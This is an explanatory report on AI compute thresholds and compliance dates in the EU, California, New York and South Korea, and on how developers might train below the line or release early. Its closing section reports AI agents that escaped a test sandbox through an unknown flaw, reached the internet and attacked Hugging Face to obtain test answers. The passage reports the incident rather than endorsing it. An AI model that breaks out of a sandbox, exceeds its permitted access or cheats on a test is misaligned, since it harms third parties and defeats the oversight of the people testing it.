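# How AI developers respond to compute thresholds and compliance dates: training below the line and releasing before the deadline

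## Compute thresholds and compliance dates in AI law

Lawmakers use compute thresholds to decide which AI models to regulate. A developer who uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model takes on certain duties, which usually begin on a date that lawmakers fix months or years ahead. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have passed such laws, and the United States had a federal order with a compute threshold from October 2023 until January 2025.

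A developer who knows the compute threshold and the compliance date can plan a training run that stays below the threshold or try to release a model before the date.

### Training compute

The models these laws cover are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts as it processes text or other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation on decimal numbers. The similar abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second, which is a speed, but FLOP here is always a count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's performance would then be the car's speed.

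For language models there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those the formula includes only the active parameters.

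Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's stricter duties begin above 10^25 FLOP, so this model is 10 percent below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that a single Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI training, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 such chips for a little over five weeks. A real run would need more chip-weeks, because chips never work at their rated speed the whole time.

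### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute is one of the few useful facts about a model that are available before release, when regulators want to know which models need attention. A developer can estimate it from the planned size of the model and its data, as in the example above, and can count it once training is over. Heim and Koessler point out that the companies that supply computing capacity could confirm how much a developer used without learning anything proprietary. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also excludes university groups and small firms without a separate exemption.

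Compute also loosely tracks the risks that worry lawmakers. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developer never intended. Each of these steps is less reliable than the one before. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the relationship between compute and error as fairly smooth, but the relationship between compute and real-world ability as uneven. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, could barely do arithmetic, and the ability appeared rather abruptly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

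Where to set a threshold is a matter of judgment. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, acknowledge great uncertainty about how much risk goes with a given amount of compute. They expect some models above a threshold to be of little concern and some below it to be dangerous. The law treats a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP very differently from one trained with 1.02 × 10^25, but the difference in compute does not make the first safe and the second unsafe.

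Heim and Koessler also list resistance to circumvention among the merits of compute. They reason that a developer who cuts compute to get under the line will usually end up with a weaker model, which poses less risk. This holds while the model's design and training method stay fixed, but they don't stay fixed for long. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, there would be four doublings in three years, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would then achieve what takes 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

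Heim and Koessler acknowledge this and regard it as gradual progress across the field, which they distinguish from active circumvention. That seems fair for the field as a whole, but it is less reassuring about a single developer with better methods than its rivals. That developer can use its advantage to train a stronger model above the line or to match its rivals' models while staying below it. They also cite estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

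They conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter to select models for notification and testing, and that the test results should then determine what precautions a developer must take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches much the same conclusion and adds that any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

### The main rules

| Rule | Threshold | Duty triggered | Application date | Status, December 2026 |
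|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indication, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | 2 August 2025 | In force; the European Commission has had power to fine since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 2 August 2025 | In force; the Commission has had power to fine since 2 August 2026 |
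| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Notify the government of training, report on security, share the results of adversarial tests | Issued 30 October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | All: a transparency report for each new model, incident reports. Large developers: a published safety framework, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | 1 January 2026 | In force |
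| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations; further duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Close to California's, plus a disclosure filing and a share of the regulator's costs for large developers | 1 January 2027 | Signed, not yet in force |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, set by presidential decree | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life; keep a system for handling safety incidents | 22 January 2026 | In force |

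The two EU figures differ in legal weight. The higher one, 10^25 FLOP, is in Article 51 of the Act, *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a systemic-risk model. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also decide to classify a model this way based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its compute. A developer who stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore avoids the presumption, but the Commission can still classify the model as systemic-risk. Article 51 also directs the Commission to amend the threshold when progress in algorithms or hardware makes that necessary.

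The lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding. It helps to show whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model above this figure may be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may still be general enough.

An application date is the day from which a duty binds, and an enforcement date is the day from which the regulator can investigate and fine. Article 113, among the Act's *Final provisions* (2024), makes the chapter on general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, but not the article on fines for those models. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* put the start of enforcement a year later, on 2 August 2026, and give providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August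 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in sensitive fields like education, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

The US executive order set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, but President Trump revoked it on entering office. California's legislature also passed a bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to "frontier models", meaning broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute,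 so the developer cannot wait for the final count before complying.

SB 53 sets two tiers of duties based on revenue. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases one and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. So a small company that crosses 10^26 operations takes on fairly light duties. A large company has all of these duties for its frontier models, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a new model that it keeps below the threshold.

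New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). One change is relevant to developers' incentives. The original test for a large developer was based on compute, and the amended test is based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) still differs from California's law in places. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and civil penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

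The amendment also moved the New York Act's effective date from 90 days after it became law to 1 January 2027, about a year after the governor first signed it. Developers had much less warning in California. The governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Three months is probably too short to reschedule a large training run, though a company with a nearly finished model could bring its release forward. The EU AI Act's first duties for general-purpose models applied a year after it entered into force, which is enough time to change training plans as well.

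More rules of this type are likely. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It also argues that California still has to get the choice of which companies to cover right as it implements the law.

### Gaming, evasion and acceleration

Threshold gaming means lawfully sizing or structuring a model, or counting its compute, in order to stay below a threshold. The developer in the earlier example games the threshold if it had planned to train on 17 trillion tokens and cuts the run to 15 trillion because of the EU's threshold. Evasion means breaking the rule by concealment or false reporting, as when the same developer trains on 17 trillion tokens and tells the Commission it used 15 trillion. Pre-deadline acceleration means bringing forward a training run or a release so that it happens before a rule applies. For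 example, a company with a model due in September 2025 might have released it in the EU that July and gained two more years to comply.

Legal scholars use the word "avoision" for conduct in the grey area between honest avoidance and evasion, which obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply the idea to the EU AI Act and count conduct as avoision only if it is lawful, runs against the Act's intent and makes economic sense for the firm. One precedent they cite is that when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to breed plants with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition.

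They call the version that involves compute "FLOP-gaming" and describe several ways to do it. A developer can build a small model that performs as well as larger ones. It can also train a large model, use it to teach a smaller one (distillation), and release only the smaller one. A third method, which comes close to evasion, is to spread training over many scattered devices, so that the total compute is very hard to measure and the developer has an excuse for not knowing that it crossed the threshold.

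Not all threshold gaming is avoision, though. A developer who stays under the line by accepting a weaker model has hardly defeated a law aimed at the most capable models, but one who gets the same capability from less compute has come much closer. Outsiders may struggle to tell either from a developer who simply wanted a model that was cheaper to run, because the definition of avoision depends on motive and companies seldom publish their reasons for choosing a particular size. Yew and colleagues, writing before most of the Act applied, found little documented avoision of it and relied on precedents from other fields.

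A rule that forecasters expect to slow AI development may speed it up in the months before the rule applies. It may also fail to cover capable models whose developers kept them below the compute threshold.

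## When it pays to train a smaller model

A developer who stays below a compute threshold avoids the cost of complying with the law but gives up part of the model's value. Taxpayers face a similar choice in countries where a small rise in income can cause a large rise in tax. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) studied Pakistan, where a person who moved into a higher tax bracket paid the higher rate on their whole income. Suppose the rate is 5 percent on incomes up to 100,000 rupees and 10 percent on incomes above that. Someone who earns 100,001 rupees then owes about 5,000 rupees more than someone who earns 100,000.

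Economists call such a jump a notch. Ordinary tax brackets create a kink instead, because the higher rate applies only to income above the cutoff. Earning one rupee over the cutoff therefore adds almost nothing to the tax owed.

People who earn just above a notch could work less and take home more. Those who earn a little more than that do take home more than they would at the notch, but not enough to justify the extra work, so they also do better to stop at the cutoff. The result is bunching, an excess of incomes just below the cutoff with a gap just above it. Kleven and Waseem found this pattern in Pakistani tax records for 2006 to 2008. It disappeared when a 2008 reform gave wage earners the option of a schedule without notches.

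A compute threshold is also a notch, meaning that the duties all apply as soon as a model crosses it. Many of them cost about as much for a model 2 percent over the threshold as for one at twice the threshold.

### A model of the choice

Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same amount, v dollars, to what a model is worth to its developer. Let c be the compute in a training run and p the price of a unit of compute. Without any regulation, the developer's net gain from the run is

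v·log10(c) − p·c

The term log10(c) goes up by one each time compute rises tenfold. Each tenfold step brings the same gain but costs ten times as much as the last, so beyond some size more compute isn't worth buying. At the best size, one more unit of compute adds exactly its own price in value. The slope of log10(c) is 0.434/c, so the preferred size c* satisfies

0.434·v / c* = p, which gives p·c* = 0.434·v

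In other words, the developer's preferred compute bill is 0.434 times v.

Now add a law that imposes a fixed compliance cost, K, on any run above a threshold T. A developer whose preferred size is below T carries on as before. Take one whose preferred size is r times the threshold, with r greater than 1. It can train at its preferred size and pay K, or it can stop at T. A size in between makes no sense, because the developer would pay K and still not have the model it wanted. The two options are worth:

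- at the preferred size: v·log10(rT) − 0.434·v − K
- at the threshold: v·log10(T) − 0.434·v/r

The last term is smaller at the threshold because a run r times smaller costs r times less. Subtracting the second line from the first and setting K aside, the larger run is better by

v·[log10(r) − 0.434·(1 − 1/r)]

Inside the brackets, the first term is the value lost by shrinking the model and the second is the money saved on compute. The developer cuts training compute to the threshold if the whole expression is less than K.

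As an example with invented figures, let v be $500 million and K be $20 million. A developer planning to use 1.5 times the threshold compute would lose about $16 million by staying at the threshold. That is less than K, so it trains the smaller model. A developer planning to use twice the threshold would lose about $42 million, so it trains the larger model and pays to comply. The break-even point is r ≈ 1.59, so developers would shrink only models planned at up to about 60 percent above the threshold.

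That band is wide for such a modest cost. In the example, K is about 9 percent of the preferred compute bill of $217 million, yet a developer can come out ahead by giving up more than a third of its compute to avoid it. Near the preferred size, the last units of compute are worth barely more than they cost, so the developer loses little by doing without them. If v is again $500 million, a developer that prefers to train on 17 trillion tokens loses only about $1.6 million by cutting the run to 15 trillion to get under the EU's line.

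The table keeps v at $500 million and varies K. The last two columns show how long a developer takes to grow through the band.

| Compliance cost K | Largest preferred run that shrinks | Months in the band, compute growing 5× a year | Months in the band, compute growing 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.10 × threshold | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| $5 million | 1.25 × threshold | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| $20 million | 1.59 × threshold | 3.4 | 13.7 |
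| $100 million | 3.13 × threshold | 8.5 | 33.8 |

### How long the motive lasts

If a developer's preferred compute grows fourfold a year, it rises from the threshold to 1.59 times the threshold in four months. After that, the developer would rather comply than shrink its largest model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which shortens the period to about three and a half months. A developer whose compute grows by half each year would spend nearly 14 months between those two levels, and one with a flat budget could stay there indefinitely.

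Growth at the leading companies may slow. They have expanded faster than the world's supply of AI chips partly because they use only some of it. Epoch AI expects they may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on total chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and a developer growing at that rate would need six months to cross the band.

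The fivefold figure may already be too high for some leading developers. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and three years of fivefold growth would take that to 2.6 × 10^27. But Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Leading companies usually keep such figures secret, so outside estimates of the trend are partly guesswork. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, but total spending is a poor substitute because it also pays for serving customers and for experiments. If the compute in a single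 run grows more slowly than the trend suggests, even a leading developer could have a motive to stay below a line for a year or more.

Developers also train large models one at a time, and each may use several times the compute of the last. A company that trains one flagship a year, each with five times the compute of the one before, can easily go from half the threshold to two and a half times the threshold with no run in between. If the timing is random, the chance that one of its runs falls between the threshold and 1.59 times the threshold is about 29 percent. So even if every developer followed the model exactly, most of the fastest-growing ones would never have a flagship worth shrinking.

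As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gives each new group of developers who reach it a stronger reason to stop there, unless compliance gets cheaper too. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. If training costs fell in line with chip prices, the run at the threshold in the example would cost about $41 million after three years, down from $137 million. Developers near the threshold would then have smaller budgets, and a K of $20 million would be large by comparison. It would then deter developers who wanted to use up to 2.1 times the threshold.

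### What compliance costs

The $20 million in the example is a placeholder. A real estimate of the cost of the EU's stricter duties would have to include testing, risk assessment, incident reporting, security, any delay to the release, and the legal risk of getting something wrong.

Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, which gives a fair idea of the work involved. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that a developer must decide in advance what levels of risk are acceptable, then document its approach in a company framework and in a report on the model. According to Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, a team's first model report has to cover, among other things, how it evaluated the model and the conditions under which testers attacked it. Developers also have a continuing duty to report incidents.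 *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* gives the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten days if the developer's model is responsible for a death.

In one of the more detailed estimates, The Future Society, a policy organisation, put the cost of compliance for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at about €1 million, or 0.42 percent of the total investment in the model. About half pays for an extra five-person team to evaluate the model for four months at San Francisco salaries. Outside evaluators account for €138,000, and documentation and quality management for €360,000. For a model ten times larger, the total rises only to €1.4 million.

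If K were €1 million, the band would extend only about 10 percent above the line. That estimate is probably too low for this purpose. The Future Society was pricing a 2023 European Parliament draft and arguing that the rules could safely be stricter. It deliberately assumed high staffing costs, but it counted only evaluation, documentation and quality management, leaving out the cost of stronger security, delays and legal risk.

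Those omitted items could easily be larger than the ones it counted. If a model would earn $240 million a year, losing a month of sales to extra testing would cost $20 million. As for legal risk, Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million. If the stricter duties raised its chance of that fine by 5 percentage points, they would add $15 million to K. These probabilities and revenues are again invented, but they illustrate how K can be much higher for a large company even when the paperwork is the same.

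Two older figures are a poor guide to K. Yew and colleagues quote estimates that compliance with the Act could cost as much as €400,000, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. Both come from work on AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a tool for screening job applicants, and frontier model developers have different duties. Applied to the $217 million compute bill in the example, 17 percent would make K about $37 million, more than 80 times the other figure. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a 2024 estimate from Germany's statistical office of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that is also for a high-risk system. The paper notes that the code gives no cost, only a remark that work on systemic risk deserves significant time and money.

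K should include only what a developer would save by staying below the line. A company that would test its models for dangerous capabilities anyway saves nothing on those tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the code's safety and security measures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code goes far beyond current industry practice. Both can be true, because a company may describe a practice without carrying it out as thoroughly as the code requires, and different companies may have adopted different measures. The saving is probably small for the companies with the most developed safety programmes and much larger for a developer with none.

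Complying with the rules also costs a company more for its first model over the threshold than for its second. Once the company has written a framework, secured its systems and set up incident reporting, another model mainly needs its own tests and report. Christoph suggests that a developer could design its European documentation so that regulators elsewhere can use it too, which would lower the cost of crossing a second jurisdiction's threshold. The duties in California's SB 53 are also fairly flexible. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them.

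Some benefits of being regulated reduce K further. CSET argues that companies that sign the code gain legal certainty and trust, and have a lighter administrative burden than companies that prove compliance in other ways. A bank or hospital might prefer a model from a regulated developer. If that preference were worth more than the cost of compliance, K would be negative and the developer would have no reason to stay below the threshold. But most of the advantages CSET lists are relative to other companies above the threshold. A developer below it could also try to win customers' trust by publishing the same tests voluntarily, so regulation adds only the trust that voluntary disclosure can't provide.

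### Weak points in the model

The formula holds only if a developer who cuts compute has no other way to improve the model. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that thresholds could encourage developers to game them, and it lists several other sources of capability, such as cleaner data, better architectures and improvements after the main training run. Cohere develops models and so has an interest in these rules, but its technical point is sound. Epoch AI notes that developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and training models to reason, and that regulatory frameworks often don't count the compute these methods use. A developer who stops at the threshold has a net loss equal to the lost value minus the money saved on compute. If such methods recovered half of that loss at no extra cost, the top of the band in the example would rise from 1.59 times the threshold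 to nearly twice the threshold.

The choice is harder because a developer picks the size of a run months before it knows how good the model will be. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first training stage, can help forecast the model's strength at that point. Later training can change that strength considerably. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. A developer near a threshold would therefore want to reserve some compute for later training. If it leaves 10 percent of its allowance unused, staying below the line means giving up more compute, and the band in which a smaller model is worthwhile shrinks from 59 percent to about 43 percent above the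 threshold.

For the same reason, models may not cluster tightly at the line even if many developers are avoiding it. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, which uses South African tax records, models taxpayers who can't choose their income exactly and so are spread around a cutoff. It also finds that people and firms seem to treat the point where they first start paying tax as a notch, where the total bill jumps, although it is only a kink, where the tax rate on additional income rises. A company about to become regulated for the first time might likewise overestimate the cost.

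Among taxpayers in Pakistan who would have been better off earning less, about 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed didn't lower their incomes. Kleven and Waseem found that more experienced filers made this mistake less often, and they attribute much of it to people misunderstanding or not noticing the incentive. That is less likely at a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run and employs lawyers to read the rules. Its obstacles would be practical, such as chips it has already reserved or customers who expect a model of a certain quality.

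Competition can weaken or strengthen the motive to train a smaller model. In the formula, value rises smoothly with compute, but customers can switch to a rival's slightly better model. For a developer competing to have the best model, v may be much higher than in the example. At a v of $1 billion, the developer would shrink only runs up to 1.38 times the threshold. A developer that competes on price or on service in a particular language would lose less with a somewhat weaker model, and at a v of $200 million it would shrink any run up to about 2.1 times the threshold.

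Staying below the EU's line doesn't guarantee that a developer avoids the duties, because the Commission can classify a smaller model as systemic-risk. If the developer puts the chance of this at one in four, the expected saving falls from $20 million to $15 million and the break-even point from 1.59 to 1.49. The chance is presumably higher for a more capable model. The Commission's power therefore mainly discourages developers who have found a way to keep their model's capability while using less compute, and has little effect on those who accept a weaker model.

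### Which developers have the strongest motive

Under the EU's rules, the developer with the strongest reason to train below 10^25 FLOP is a mid-sized one whose first model above that threshold would exceed it only slightly. If it crossed the threshold, it would have to build a compliance programme from scratch, and its compute may stay near the threshold for a year or more. The leading developers have much less reason to shrink their flagship models. Some of their smaller, cheaper models may also stay near the threshold for years, but a company that already complies for its largest model saves little by keeping a smaller one below it.

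California's law distributes the incentive to train a smaller model differently. K is small for companies below the law's revenue limit, because their duties are light. A company above the limit that already has a frontier model must publish a safety framework whatever the size of its next model. The incentive is strongest for a high-revenue company that has not yet trained a frontier model, perhaps an established technology firm new to training large models.

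The argument over a lower US threshold is about the same fixed costs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks smaller firms would find the costs of a 10^25 line harder to absorb than well-funded laboratories would. In the model, this is the effect of a higher ratio of K to v. Anthropic has recommended this line since June 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the line might affect the company more than most other developers, because it believes it trains its models more efficiently. More Claude models might be covered, but each would add little to Anthropic's costs because it already has a safety programme, whereas a smaller rival crossing the line for the first time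 would have to pay for a whole one.

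## What the rules count, and proposals to count something else

A developer near a compute threshold needs to know which operations count towards it. The approximation of six operations per parameter per token covers a single training run, but developers now train a model in several stages, often on text that another model generated, and may continue training it after release. A model can be above or below the threshold depending on whether these stages count.

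### How the EU adds up compute

Article 51 of the AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training. Under recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, this includes the compute for everything a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable. The recital's examples are pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), fine-tuning (further training on more selective material) and generating synthetic data (training material that an AI model produces).

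Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. It also uses a model with 200 billion active parameters to generate 2 trillion tokens of training text, which adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP at about two operations per parameter per token. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a reward for good results, uses another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining alone is 20 percent below the EU's line, but the total of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP is above it.

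The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* came out on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties applied. Under these guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pretraining run, and any later work by the same provider belongs to the same model, even after release. A company that releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it has therefore crossed the threshold and can't present the update as a new, small model.

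The rules are more lenient when a different company does the training. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company can't find out how much compute the original used, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If the company does become a provider, its duties cover only the modification.

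The one-third test spares the many small firms that adapt existing models, and the Commission expected few modifications to reach it. But extra training that would count in full if the original developer did it may have no legal effect if an independent company does it. The guidelines address outsourcing by counting work that others do on the provider's behalf, though regulators may still have to judge how independent a business partner is.

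The Commission can revise guidelines much more easily than legislators can amend the Act. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, shows that the Commission first suggested about 10^22 FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model, then settled on a figure ten times higher.

### Estimates, notices and exceptions

Providers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the 10^25 threshold or they know that it will. The notice must include the estimated compute and the method behind the estimate, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Recital 112 justifies the early deadline on the grounds that large training runs take a lot of planning and developers have to reserve computing capacity beforehand, so they can tell well before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.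 Under the guidelines, providers should therefore estimate the compute before the large pretraining run starts.

A developer planning a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission early on, but one planning a run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify it at all. The Commission therefore receives the least information about models just below the threshold, where any attempts to game it would show up.

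The guidelines accept two ways of estimating compute. A developer can work from the model's design, as in the six-operations formula, or from the hardware used to train it, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' rated speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. If 10,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations per second run for 30 days, assuming they reach 35 percent of their rated speed gives 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while assuming 40 percent gives 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it.

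Developers may choose any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. A developer could therefore honestly report an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually used 1.04 × 10^25. This tolerance is reasonable for a forecast made before training, but it lets a developer who wants to stay below the threshold choose the lower of two defensible estimates. A developer who conceals a training run or knowingly reports a false figure is evading the rules.

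Crossing the line creates only a presumption, which a provider can try to rebut. Under Article 52, the provider must show that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might submit test results showing that the model is much weaker than others of its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, test results and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the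 designation.

Designation is the EU's main answer to threshold gaming, because it allows regulators to act on what a model can do. But designating a model takes staff time and evidence, and the provider can dispute the result, whereas applying the presumption takes the Commission almost no work. A developer might reasonably expect the Commission to designate a few prominent models and leave most others alone.

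### California's count

SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It includes integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't leave out work by doing it in integer format. Because the definition doesn't mention synthetic data, a California developer could argue that the operations its models use to generate training text don't count, which would be hard to argue in the EU.

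| Question | EU AI Act and guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Does later training by the same developer count? | Yes | Yes |
| Does generating synthetic data count? | Yes | Not mentioned |
| When does a company that modifies another's model take on duties? | Above about a third of the original's compute | When its own training compute would exceed 10^26 |
| Must the developer notify the regulator that a model is over the line? | Yes, within two weeks | No |
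| Can a developer rebut its status? | Yes | No |
| Can the regulator include a model below the line? | Yes | No |
| Who can change the figure? | The Commission, by delegated act | The legislature |

California's approach is simpler and gives officials much less discretion. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations can be almost certain that the model is outside the definition, whereas a model just below the EU's line could still be designated. This makes a small reduction in compute more valuable to a company in California, if it has no other model above the line.

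### Unreleased models and borrowed capability

Both counts work best for a model that one company trains from scratch and then sells, but many models don't fit that description. A company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as developers use AI for their own research. They add that companies may run internal models with fewer safeguards, especially during tests.

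EU duties for general-purpose models normally begin when a provider places a model on the market. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a product for sale, with an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The recital adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. It could be read either way on whether those duties apply when a company uses an unreleased systemic-risk model to write the code behind its products.

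California's law addresses internal use more directly by requiring large developers to send risk summaries to the state. Developers can submit these confidentially, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from Cal OES, the state's emergency office. But the requirement covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Distillation is hard to fit into any compute count. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If a larger model with 500 billion active parameters wrote 1 trillion of those tokens, generating them took another 10^24 FLOP. The EU total is then 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. Recital 111 mentions generating the data but not training the model that generates it. If that training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the total omits most of the computation behind the small model's abilities.

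Counting the larger model's training in full would overcount, because a narrow translation tool that learned from a few thousand of the larger model's answers would have the same total as that model. New York's legislature tried a middle course in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered a distilled model if its teacher was a frontier model and the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. That version brought in more distilled models, but it added a second threshold that developers could stay below.

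### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with the filters that normally block such attacks turned off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

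At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, attributes this to the kinds of incident the law covers, which are unrelated to a compute threshold. The office later added that the law isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

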